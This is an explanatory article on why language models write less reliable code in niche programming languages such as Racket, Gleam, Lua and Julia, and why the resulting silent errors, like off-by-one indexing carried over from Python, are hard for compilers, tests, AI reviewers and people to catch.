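# How weaker language-model performance in niche programming languages affects safety review of generated code

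## What does reviewing generated code involve, and why would the language matter?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it goes into use. Until a few years ago, people wrote the code. Language models, AI systems that learn to continue text, now write a large share of new code, and whoever asked for a program may never read it. How well a model writes code depends partly on the programming language, because models learn mostly from public code. There is a great deal of public code in Python, but very little in Racket (a language used mainly in teaching and research) or Gleam (a young language for programs that do many things at once).

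Niche languages such as Racket and Gleam have little public code and few fluent readers. If models make more mistakes in these languages, reviewers are also less likely to notice them. The mistakes discussed here are unintentional and don't involve sabotage or deception by the model.

### How a model learns to write code

Training breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model to give more probability to the actual next token. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls this next-token prediction the most basic and most widely used task of its kind. A model's ability in Racket comes from Racket text in the training data (programs, manuals, tutorials) and from what carries over from other languages.

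Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected code from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. They used it to train Codex, a relative of the model behind GitHub's Copilot assistant, on 159 gigabytes of Python and no other programming language. Newer models are trained on more languages. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists source code in 370 languages, up from 92 in an earlier series. The model then practises on tasks that can be marked automatically. The developers plant a bug in a working project, the model tries to repair it, and the project's own tests are used to check the repair. The team made about 800,000 such tasks in about nine languages, so the model had source code to imitate in the other 360 or so but little or no practice of this kind.

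Developers also choose how much of each language a model trains on, which can make a language that is scarce in public code even scarcer in training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe one stage of training at the chip company NVIDIA in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Python made up 23.5 percent of the whole-repository code they collected, and they raised its share to 31 percent for training. They cut the share of Lua, a small scripting language, from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. They left R, a language used by statisticians, out of this portion entirely because their tools could not reliably trace how R files refer to one another.

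How much the quantity matters is something Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, measured by training 420 models on seven languages, one language at a time. They fitted each language's results to a formula:

L = (Nc/N)^α + (Dc/D)^β + L∞

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Nc, Dc, α and β are constants that differ by language, and L∞ is the error that remains after any amount of training. When D is small, the middle term is large, and the model predicts that language badly.

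Two of the results are more encouraging for niche languages. Rust, which has strict rules, needed less data than Python to approach its lowest achievable error. And a model trained on Java and the similar language C# had about a fifth less error on Java than one trained on the same Java code twice, so training on a larger, similar language may improve performance in a small one. But all seven languages have plentiful public code, so applying the formula to Racket is extrapolation.

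### What pass@1 measures

Prediction error says little about whether a program works. Chen and colleagues therefore scored programs by running them. They wrote 164 short Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it for one problem, they generated n programs, counted the c that passed, and computed

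pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. With k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n: if seven programs out of ten pass, pass@1 for that problem is 0.7, and the score for a model is the average over all problems. Codex scored 28.8 percent.

Pass@1 does not distinguish obvious failures from hidden ones, which matters for review. A program that will not start and one that runs without errors but returns the wrong number both score zero, though the user will notice the first failure immediately and may never notice the second. The score's reliability also depends on the quality of the tests.

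### One program and five checks

One of Chen and colleagues' problems asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the right answer is 12 (5 + 7), because the problem counts positions from zero, as Python does. Suppose a model writes the program in Julia, a scientific computing language that counts positions from one, but still takes every position divisible by two, as it would in Python. The program then selects 8 and 1, drops the 8 because it is even, and returns 1. This is an example of semantic carry-over, which means writing or reading one language as if it followed another's rules.

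The first check is the compiler, which translates the program into a form the machine can run. It rejects code that breaks the language's grammar or, in stricter languages, its rules about types of data. The Julia program has no such compile errors, but it has a logic error, which means it runs and gives the wrong result. *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to translate Java programs into COBOL, an old language for business computing, and ended with 279,536 translations that compiled. A language model then scored whether each translation did the same job as its original, and about a fifth fell below the paper's threshold. A model's scores are a rough guide, but the translations that compiled were clearly not all correct.

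Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. The list 5, 8, 7, 1 reveals the error in the Julia program, but 3, 3, 3, 3 does not, since both ways of counting give 6. Real test suites also miss errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests of a well-known benchmark of Python bug reports, distinguishes coverage gaps, where no test runs the changed code, from semantic blind spots, where a test runs it but accepts behaviour that only looks right. In one case, the original test tried only text passwords, and 25 proposed fixes that passed it failed once a test supplied a password of another data type. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect on short functions, where stricter tests cut the pass rates of 26 models by as much as 19 to 29 percent in relative terms, with the programs unchanged.

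A static analyser looks for faults in code without running it, by matching the text against known patterns such as an unused variable or a branch that can never run. Every line of the Julia program is legitimate Julia, so a typical analyser would flag nothing. It also has no information about which positions the user meant.

Checking whether a program does what was asked requires a reader. An AI reviewer is a language model asked to find faults in code, and it can read the request along with the program. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current models on 90 patches to a Python web framework. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review tool. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter tests and a manual recheck. The models could run code and write their own tests, yet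 every model accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches at every level of effort. This somewhat overstates the weakness, because for 32 of the 55 the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. However, the patches were in Python, the language in which an AI reviewer ought to be strongest.

The human reviewer comes last and usually works on a pull request, a set of proposed changes that needs approval before it joins the main program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company. Among those asked what had changed since AI-assisted writing arrived, 40 percent said they met subtly incorrect code more often and 26 percent said less often. One interviewee described a fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone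 viewed their mail, which the team realised only after the change had gone in. Reviewers are also paying less attention to individual lines, with 71 percent saying that their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent. These are self-reports from a single firm, but a mistake in counting positions would be in the lines that such a reviewer skims.

Often no person reviews generated code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and revise their work over many steps. Sixty-one percent got no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59 percent had only AI reviewers and 10 percent had only human ones, so about one in six of all the pull requests had any human reviewer. In projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, people's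 pull requests went unreviewed slightly more often than agents' did.

A coding agent usually runs the compiler and any existing tests before submitting code, and it fixes what they flag. The remaining faults are disproportionately silent errors, which produce no error message and are noticed only if someone checks the result or reads the code.

### How much public code each language has

Researchers call a language high-resource if public code in it is plentiful, low-resource if it is scarce, and no-resource if models have had almost none to train on. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports the number of public GitHub repositories for nine languages on 2 July 2025.

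| Language | Class | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Python | high-resource | 21,500,000 |
| Java | high-resource | 18,700,000 |
| R | low-resource | 981,000 |
| Lua | low-resource | 517,000 |
| Haskell | low-resource | 155,000 |
| Julia | low-resource | 81,000 |
| Racket | low-resource | 22,200 |
| Gleam | no-resource | 2,900 |
| MoonBit | no-resource | 400 |

Python has almost a thousand repositories for each one in Racket. The classes are coarse, since R and Racket are in the same class even though R has 44 times as many repositories. The number of repositories also doesn't determine how well a model will do. Most models that Giagnorio and colleagues tried did better on Lua than on R, which they attributed to Lua's similarity to Python. Which languages belong in a class also changes over time. Only 560 Gleam repositories existed before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff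 for any of their models, and a model trained in 2026 has more Gleam code to learn from.

### Scarce data and scarce readers

The word "niche" conflates a shortage of training data with a shortage of people who can read the code. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) classes Rust as low-resource but also reports that it has 3.5 million developers. A model may write worse Rust than Python, but a firm can still hire a Rust reviewer.

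COBOL is widely used, but little of it is available for training models. *COBOLAssist* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate of about 220 billion lines in use. Nearly all of it is held by banks, insurers and government offices, where model developers can't collect it. Dau and colleagues found 40,829 distinct COBOL files on GitHub, from which they got 31,492 programs that compiled, totaling about 38 million tokens. The US Social Security Administration alone had over 60 million lines of COBOL in June 2010, according to its Office of the Inspector General, which is more lines than there are tokens in that public collection.

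The agency also still had people who could read its code. Route Fifty's *Rewriting business processes key to SSA modernization* (2016) reported that most of the people who built the systems still worked there, and that the agency worried less about cost than about who would take over when they retired. Whether there are enough readers therefore depends on the organization and changes over time. A small company of Haskell enthusiasts may have enough, while a laboratory where nobody programs has too few even for Python.

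### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about niche languages rests on four claims, and evidence could break any of them.

1. Models err more in languages they have trained on least. Equal pass@1 on the same tasks in every language would refute this, and a gap that closes with each new generation of models would turn it into history. Giagnorio and colleagues did find a gap, but in models from 2024 and 2025.

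2. Some of the extra errors are silent. If nearly all of them were compile errors, a weak model would waste people's time and do little other harm. That is close to what Giagnorio and colleagues saw in Gleam and MoonBit, where most failures broke the language's grammar. In the low-resource languages such failures were typically under a tenth of the total. The remainder includes crashes as well as wrong answers, so it does not measure silent errors directly.

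3. Few people are in a position to catch them. The claim fails if reviewers who do not know a language find its errors about as well as those who do, or if the organisations that use niche languages keep fluent staff. It also loses much of its force if human reviewers rarely catch such errors in Python either, because then a missing reader costs little.

4. The substitutes for human readers are weak in the same places. An AI reviewer that learned from the same thin supply of Racket may share the author's misunderstanding, and so may a test that a model wrote. Engineers call this a common-mode failure: several checks miss the same fault for the same reason. When Giagnorio and colleagues had ChatGPT draft tests in Gleam and MoonBit, the drafts needed major repairs because the model did not know the languages. Against the claim would count any automatic check that catches as large a share of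 errors in niche languages as in Python. The likeliest candidates are those that owe nothing to a model's training, such as a strict compiler, or tests that people derive from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do that exists separately from the program.

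## How far does reliability fall outside Python?

Testing whether a model is less reliable in Racket than in Python requires giving it the same tasks in both languages. Few studies do this. Most take their problems from each language's own projects, so a low score may only mean that the problems were hard. Most of the studies with matched tasks suggest that models are less reliable in niche languages. The rest disagree with one another, and in one of them the highest score is for a fairly uncommon language.

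### The same tasks in nine languages

Giagnorio and colleagues prepared three sets of short problems in nine languages. Each problem has a description, the first line of a function for the model to complete, and tests. For the hardest set, they took 227 problems from the hard tier of an older benchmark, leaving out duplicates and problems that only made sense in one language. They inspected the translations by hand, and Gleam's creator looked over 50 of them and suggested mainly changes of style. Four models then attempted every problem ten times. Their pass@1 on the hardest set, in percent, was:

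| Language | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77.7 | 88.9 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Java | 59.3 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
| R | 55.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 40.3 |
| Lua | 65.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| Haskell | 53.8 | 84.0 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Julia | 52.4 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Racket | 32.3 | 52.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| Gleam | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

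Every model scored 37 to 45 points higher in Python than in Racket, and every model failed almost completely in Gleam and MoonBit. The pattern is less clear for the languages in between. o3-mini did nearly as well in Haskell as in Java, while both Qwen models did slightly worse in Haskell than in Racket, even though Racket has a seventh as many repositories.

The gap is smaller on easier problems. Across all three sets, the average was 79 percent for the high-resource languages, 62 percent for the low-resource ones and 9 percent for Gleam and MoonBit. Even 9 percent overstates how well the models know those two languages. One of the easy problems, for example, asks for the volume of a cube, and the MoonBit answer is a line that would also work in Java.

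The training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini ends in October 2023. o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o in Haskell, 25 higher in R and 20 higher in Racket. More recent training data can't explain the improvement, though the two models may differ in ways other than reasoning. In Gleam, where both models had little training data to draw on, o3-mini did no better.

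The gap between Python and Racket shrank from 45 points with GPT-4o to 37 with o3-mini, but the improvement in Racket matters less to a reviewer than the smaller gap suggests, because failures fell proportionally faster in Python. GPT-4o failed about three times as often in Racket as in Python, and o3-mini failed more than four times as often.

All four models are old, and newer ones have more Gleam code to learn from, so the near-zero scores probably understate how well current models can write Gleam. The scores are a better guide to how a model would perform in a language it has never seen, such as a company's in-house language.

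### What a little training data buys

Giagnorio and colleagues also measured how much a small amount of code helps. They collected 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit, including the official manuals, and removed files that overlapped with the test problems. They then continued the training of two Qwen base models. A base model continues text but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so they restored that ability with arithmetic on the model's parameters:

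W_new = W_retrained + (W_instruct − W_base)

W_base is the set of parameters of the original base model, W_retrained is the set after the extra Gleam or MoonBit training, and W_instruct is the set for the developer's instruction-following version. The difference in brackets is what instruction training changed, and adding it takes almost no computing power.

On the hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 26.1 percent in Gleam and 32.6 percent in MoonBit. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.3 and 19.8 percent, so the paper's headline figure of more than 25 percent holds only for the larger model. Adding sample programs or manual extracts to the prompt helped much less. GPT-4o's best result in Gleam was 2.2 percent.

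The MoonBit score is almost the same as Qwen 2.5 Coder's score in Racket with no extra training. Training on a few million lines' worth of text can therefore help a model that fails almost every problem, but it still fails two hard problems in three. The retrained model also makes fewer mistakes, but a smaller share of them are obvious. Before the extra training, most of the failed programs broke the language's grammar. The training alone cut that share to less than a fifth, so most of the remaining failures were grammatically valid programs that crashed or gave a wrong result, though Gleam's type checks may still stop some of them.

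### A Python score as a guide to other languages

Most published coding scores are for Python and may not carry over to other languages. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the same programming-contest problems in twelve languages. Each program reads and prints text, so the researchers could run the same tests on every language without translating them. For the main comparison, they used only problems published between February and May 2025, because scores were suspiciously high on older problems that the models might have seen in training.

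The averages differed even though none of the twelve languages is as rare as Racket. Python had the highest, at 48 percent, followed by Java and C++ at about 44. Most of the others were between 33 and 39 percent, and Scala, which runs on the same platform as Java, was below 29.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 64.4 and 63.6 percent in Python, but 2.8 and 61.9 percent in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the NVIDIA model's sharp drop to a lack of explicit training in several languages. Python scores can also be a poor guide to choosing between large models. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B in Python (74.0 percent against 71.1), but 23 points lower in Rust.

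GPT-OSS-120B is also the best evidence that the gap can nearly vanish among popular languages. Its score was within two points of its Python score in eight of the eleven other languages. It dropped most in Scala and C#, to 54.1 and 57.3 percent, and the test setup may partly explain this. The paper's appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, a version from 2016 that can fail to compile correct programs written in present-day Scala. It also lists Mono, an older implementation of C#, but the main text names a newer C# toolchain, so it isn't clear which one ran the programs.

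When GPT-OSS-120B had ten tries at each problem, it produced at least one correct program for 84 percent of the problems in Scala and 87 percent in Python, a gap of 3 points compared with 17 at pass@1. In Rust, Qwen3-235B-Thinking rose from 48 percent at pass@1 to 82 percent with ten tries. These models can usually produce a correct program in their weaker languages, but they do it less consistently. The extra tries do little to help a user who can't tell which of the ten programs is right. Wrong answers were the most common kind of failure for every model, in Python and elsewhere, although compiled languages such as Rust and C++ added more compile errors than Python did.

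### Elixir in first place

The most striking contrary result comes from *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent that tested more than 40 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages. Most of the models did best in Elixir, a language for programs that handle many connections at once. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 86.9 percent of the Elixir problems and 42.3 percent of the Python ones. Racket, which was near the bottom on matched tasks, also had a very high score here, at 73.0 percent.

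José Valim, who created Elixir, argues in Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* that the language's design and stability help models. An Elixir function can't alter a value that another part of the program is using. It takes what it needs as input and returns any changes as output, so a model can work on one function without tracking the rest. Elixir's documentation is separate from programmers' comments, and its examples can run as tests, so the examples that a model learns from are likely to work. The language has also stayed on version 1 since 2014, so old tutorials are still correct.

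How Chou and colleagues built the benchmark suggests a more mundane explanation. A language model wrote programs and test inputs, the researchers ran the programs to get the expected outputs, and the model then wrote matching problem descriptions. For 14 of the 20 languages, including Elixir and Racket, they translated leftover problems from a more common language. To remove easy problems, they had a weaker model attempt each one ten times and discarded those it solved every time.

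That filter removes fewer easy problems in languages where the weaker model is less reliable. Suppose the model solves an easy problem 99 percent of the time in Python but only 70 percent of the time in Elixir. Its chance of solving the problem ten times in a row is about 90 percent in Python (0.99^10) and about 3 percent in Elixir (0.7^10). The filter will probably remove the problem from the Python set but leave it in the Elixir set, where a stronger model solves it easily. Chou and colleagues report that their filter performed poorly in low-resource languages, leaving many problems that were trivial for the best models.

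The scores fit this account fairly well. Six languages (R, Ruby, Elixir, Julia, Swift and Racket) were tested with problems translated from Python, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored at least 13 points higher in each of them than in Python. It's unlikely that all six are easier for a model than Python, especially since scores in R, Julia and Racket were far below those in Python on matched tasks.

The filter doesn't obviously explain why Elixir beat the other five, though, so Valim may be partly right. His point about values that can't change is the weakest, because Haskell's can't either, and three of the four models scored more than 20 points lower in Haskell than in Python on the matched tasks. His points about documentation and stability are more plausible, because they concern the quality of the training text, which a count of repositories doesn't measure. Nobody has tested them separately,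 and Valim has an interest in the answer. A fair test would give models the same unfiltered problems in Elixir, Python and a few languages with about as much public code as Elixir.

### Repairs in real projects

Short exercises differ from everyday programming. In repair tests, an agent receives a real project and a report of a bug or missing feature. It succeeds if its changes make the relevant failing tests pass without breaking the others. Agents often no longer do best in Python on these repair tests.

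*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eleven models. Rust was the best or joint-best language for eight of them, and Go was the worst for all eleven. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues trained a model on earlier repair attempts and tested it on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repairs in nine languages. The model also did best in Rust, narrowly ahead of Java, and worst in Go. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues tested seven models on 60 repairs in each of five languages. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in Python and worst in Go, while the other six models did worst in Scala. *LoLBench* (2026) gave 28 agents larger tasks in big software systems and also counted partial success, measured as the share of target tests each agent passed.

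| Study and model | Measure (percent) | Python | Java | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench*, GPT 5.5 | tasks solved | 78.0 | 86.0 | 61.9 | 93.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 124-billion-parameter model | tasks solved | not tested | 72.9 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Badertdinov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | tasks solved | 36.1 | not tested | 15.0 | 28.9 |
| *LoLBench*, mean of 28 agents | target tests passed | 31.7 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 46.3 |

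These results don't establish that models are better at Rust than at Python, because each language's problems come from different projects and nobody has shown that they are equally hard. Java, for example, had the lowest average of any language in *LoLBench* but the highest in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), another set of repository tasks, at 37 percent compared with 13 percent for JavaScript.

The quality of the problems also varies. Badertdinov and colleagues looked for flaws such as tests that require a function name missing from the description. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34 percent of a sample of clean problems within three tries, but 4 percent of the flawed ones. A language with more flawed problems will therefore look harder than it is. The researchers also accepted smaller and less active projects in the rarer languages to get enough problems, so the kind of software differs between languages too.

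Some of the differences between languages may be due to chance, because the samples are small. With 60 problems per language, the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 24 to 48 percent in Python and from 18 to 39 percent in Rust. Its deficit in Go only just exceeds that uncertainty. Other samples are smaller. SWE-bench Multilingual has only twelve problems in C++, so each one changes the score by about eight percentage points. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), where agents reorganise existing code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.6 percent in Rust and Kimi-K2.5 scored 18.2 percent. Those scores equal 7 out of 11 and 2 out of 11, so the comparison may be based on only eleven problems.

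Go's repeated poor results are weaker evidence than they seem because the studies aren't all independent. GPT 5.5's score of 61.9 percent matches 26 out of 42, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 42 Go problems. The scores for other languages also fit its problem counts, so *Claw-SWE-Bench* probably reuses SWE-bench Multilingual's problems. On the matched contest problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored only about a point lower in Go than in Python. This suggests that the low Go repair scores are due more to hard problems than to models being bad at Go.

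The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of languages. Agents in *LoLBench* did better in Rust than in Python when measured by tests passed, but the best agent fully completed 32 percent of tasks in Python, while no agent completed more than about 14 percent in Rust.

### The newest models

The models in the matched comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. *Longtail-SWE* (November 2026) comes closest to an up-to-date measurement. It has 202 tasks from 129 projects in 13 underrepresented languages, and two-thirds of the tasks involve building a core feature. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5 percent on the first attempt, and GPT 6.1 Sol solved about 78 percent.

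These scores are high for work in whole projects, so current models are unlikely to be helpless outside the popular languages. But there is no matching set of Python tasks to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed. Claude Opus 5.5 failed nearly one task in five at the first attempt, and 11 percent of tasks remained unsolved after three attempts.

Reliability also depends on the model. Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, solved 44 percent of the same tasks on the first attempt and 73 percent within ten attempts. A firm that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps because its code is confidential, may get far less reliable programs than the leading scores suggest.

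Models also tend to be better at writing tests in Python. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) asked agents to write a test that reproduces a reported bug, a useful first step in checking a repair. Python was the only language in which all twelve combinations of agent and model beat their own overall average. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the best overall result but succeeded on only 52.5 percent of the C++ bugs. The bugs again differ between languages, and the C++ ones may have been unusually hard. Even so, this result comes from a recent model working in a language with plentiful public code.

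### How well popularity predicts reliability

On the hard problems in the matched tasks, all four models tended to have higher pass@1 in languages with more repositories. Across the seven established languages that Giagnorio and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between number of repositories and pass@1 was between 0.71 and 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The pattern is clear in these results, but seven languages are only weak evidence.

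Much of the correlation comes from the extremes, with Python and Java at the top and Racket at or near the bottom. Among the five low-resource languages alone, the correlation is 0.9 for GPT-4o, 0.5 for o3-mini and 0.3 for each Qwen model. R has twelve times as many repositories as Julia, but this is little help in predicting which of the two a given model will handle better, and both Qwen models did better in Julia.

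Popularity is therefore most useful as a warning about languages with almost no public code. For languages with tens of thousands of repositories or more, the choice of model matters at least as much as popularity. Two models with equal Python scores were 59 points apart in Rust, a gap that Rust's popularity cannot explain. The developer's choice of training data, whether the model reasons before answering, and how closely the language resembles a bigger one can all matter more than a difference in repository counts. An organisation that wants to know how reliable a model is in Julia would learn more from testing it on fifty of its own Julia tasks than from any Python benchmark.

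Models can also become reliable in languages they now handle poorly, and the retraining experiment suggests that a modest amount of code is enough to make a large difference. Public models will remain unreliable in a company's private language, however good they become at everything else, unless the company supplies the code and manuals itself.

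## Why are some errors in unfamiliar languages hard to see?

When a model fails in Gleam, the program usually won't start, so the user finds out at once. The programs a model writes in Lua or R usually do start, and someone has to notice if they are wrong. Such errors can come from semantic carry-over, where the model follows another language's rules. Depending on the language it is writing, the effect may be a crash, an odd-looking result or a believable wrong number.

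### Borrowing from better-known languages

A model tends to produce whatever usually followed similar text in training, and its training data contains far more Python loops than Julia loops. Much of a half-written Julia loop, such as the word "for" or the name of a list, looks the same in Python, so Python's patterns influence what the model writes next. This usually helps, because addition and comparison are written similarly in most languages, but it causes errors where two languages look alike and behave differently.

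The crudest error, writing in the wrong language altogether, is easy to catch because a Java compiler, for example, will immediately reject a Python function. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Language Confusion*, studied about 75,000 programs from ten models, most of them small. One model, asked to complete a Java function that finds the last two digits of a factorial, instead wrote a Python function and three tests, two of which were wrong. Models that used the wrong language tended to switch to Python or between similar-looking languages such as C# and Java, and the result was usually valid code in the language they switched to. Compressing the models by storing their parameters less precisely made the confusion worse. This matters to firms that run models on their own computers, since compression is a common way to make a model fit.

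Models also invent library functions, often because a similar language has one. Python has a built-in function called sum that adds up a list. Lua's table library includes table.insert and table.concat, so table.sum looks right, but it doesn't exist. Lua reports the error only when the program reaches the line that calls it. If that line handles a rare event, the program may run for months before it fails. A Java or Rust compiler would reject the equivalent program before it ran. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) makes the same point about undeclared variables, which cause compile errors in compiled languages but may cause only runtime errors in interpreted ones, such as Lua, R and Python.

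### How models represent several languages

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a technique called the logit lens to study how much of a model's internal processing is shared between programming languages. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the prediction. The logit lens applies the final read-out step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

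They applied this to two small Llama models translating code. In one example, as a model translated a loop from Java to Rust, its middle layers favoured words such as "range" and "until", which belong to Python, Go, Ruby or English but aren't keywords in Java or Rust. "Until" appeared where Rust uses two dots to mark a range. Kargaran and colleagues also searched for neurons that serve only one language. For C# and Java, they struggled to find any that they could switch off without harming the model's performance in other languages.

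These models seem to form a general idea, such as a range of numbers, and convert it to a particular language's notation in the later layers. Details from the wrong language could carry over during that conversion, but the experiment doesn't show this happening. The researchers supplied the correct code at each step, so going through other languages seems to be a normal part of producing correct code. They also used popular languages, for which the models had plenty of examples to learn the details from.

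Models differ in how much they use the same neurons for different programming languages. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, using two coding models with about seven billion parameters each. Qwen's model used some of the same neurons for both languages in six pairs, and DeepSeek's in all seven. Overall, the overlap was almost twice as large in DeepSeek's model. If this overlap does contribute to carry-over, two models with similar benchmark scores could differ in how prone they are to it. This remains a guess, because Wilam did not measure mistakes.

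*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) complicates the idea that models think in Python and translate. Diera and colleagues compared three models' representations of solutions to the same contest problems in eleven languages. Earlier studies had disagreed about which language was central, and Diera and colleagues showed that a common measure of similarity partly reflected code length. Python solutions averaged about 280 characters and Rust solutions about 1,700. In one model, the correlation between a language's code length and its measured similarity to English reached 0.96.

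After correcting for this, they found no single central language, but Python and Ruby were the most useful bridges between English descriptions and code. This suggests that Python's influence may be strongest when someone describes a program in English, as most people do. When a model translates between programming languages, interference could come from any of several related languages. Both points are inferences, because the researchers imposed the bridge language and didn't show that models use it on their own.

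A language's relatives may help predict where interference will come from. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) sorted 19 languages into six families by similarity, pairing Haskell with Scala and Fortran with Pascal. But similar languages can have different rules. Fortran array indexes start at 1 by default, while Pascal programmers choose the starting index for each array.

### The same mistake in Lua, R and Julia

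Suppose a hospital program has to add up a patient's doses of 5, 10 and 20 milligrams, for a correct total of 35. Python numbers the positions in a list 0, 1 and 2, so a loop over those positions adds all three doses. Lua, R and Julia number them 1, 2 and 3. If a model writes the Python loop in one of these languages, the program tries to read a dose at position 0, where there isn't one, and never reaches the third dose.

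In Lua, reading a missing position returns the value nil, and adding nil to a number stops the program with an error. However, programmers often write code that treats missing values as 0. The program then adds 0, 5 and 10 and returns 15, which is less than half of the correct total but looks like an ordinary dose.

R returns an empty result for position 0, and adding a number to that result gives another empty result. The program finishes without an error but has no total to show. A person looking at the screen would probably notice the missing total, but another program might process the empty result without an error. If the next step uses R's sum function to combine this patient's total with another patient's total of 40, R returns 40 with no warning.

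Julia checks that each position exists, so the program stops at position 0 with an error message. This makes it the safest of the three languages in this case, but it doesn't catch errors from some other Python habits, as the table shows.

| Python habit | Correct answer | Lua | R | Julia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all the doses with positions 0 to 2 | 35 | 15 if missing values count as 0, otherwise an error | empty result | error |
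| Finding the last dose with position −1 | 20 | missing value | 10 and 20 | error |
| Adding the first two doses with a range from 1 to 3 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

In the second row, Python counts backwards from the end of the list, so position −1 is the last dose. In R, −1 means "leave out the first item", so R returns the other two. In the third row, the model's code correctly starts at 1 but is written as if a range stopped just before its final number, as it does in Python. The other three languages include the final number, so all of them add the third dose and return 35 without reporting an error.

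The mistake in the third row requires more knowledge of the language than the one in the first, and is harder to notice. A test with a known total would expose it immediately. It stays hidden only if nobody has worked out the correct total, or if nobody reading the code knows how the language treats the end of a range.

### Functions with the same name

Carry-over between languages also affects the best-known ones. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rounding −5.5, which produces −6 in Python and −5 in Java. Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, while Java's standard rounding function always rounds a half up to the higher number. The results also differ for 4.5, which becomes 4 in Python and 5 in Java, but both languages round 5.5 to 6, so a test that used only 5.5 would miss the difference.

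In another of their examples, a model had to count the sentences that begin with the word "I". Java and Python both have a function called split that cuts text into pieces. Java's version accepts a pattern, such as "any full stop, question mark or exclamation mark", while Python's looks for the exact characters it receives. The model wrote a correct Java program, then used a Java-style pattern in Python. The Python program searched for a sequence of symbols that doesn't occur in normal writing, so it treated the whole text as one sentence. If only the third sentence began with "I", the program would return 0 instead of 1. In this case Java interfered with Python, the language with the most public code.

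Mistakes carried over from one language to another were uncommon in a study by Chen, Yu and colleagues. They examined the errors that GPT-4 and a Qwen model made on 2,268 problems in Python and Java, leaving out programs that didn't compile. Faulty knowledge from training, which includes confusion between languages, accounted for 5.7 percent of the causes they identified, compared with 56 percent for misleading wording in the problem. Mismatched conventions for numbering positions made up 2.5 percent of the mistakes. These models are old, but the result is still a reason not to blame every wrong program on carry-over.

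The share could be much higher in less familiar languages, although the evidence is thin. *TrustedCode* (2026) tested a model on WhyML, a language for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. Misunderstood syntax caused about 30 percent of the problems in its programs. In a search function, the model used Python's division sign where WhyML needed something else. In another program, it got the remainder operation wrong, tried an unsuitable division module and repeated that error before finding a solution. In code translation, one study traced 30.5 percent of errors to mismatches between the source and target languages, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025). That figure may be higher than it would be for programs written from an English request, because a translating model is given code in the other language.

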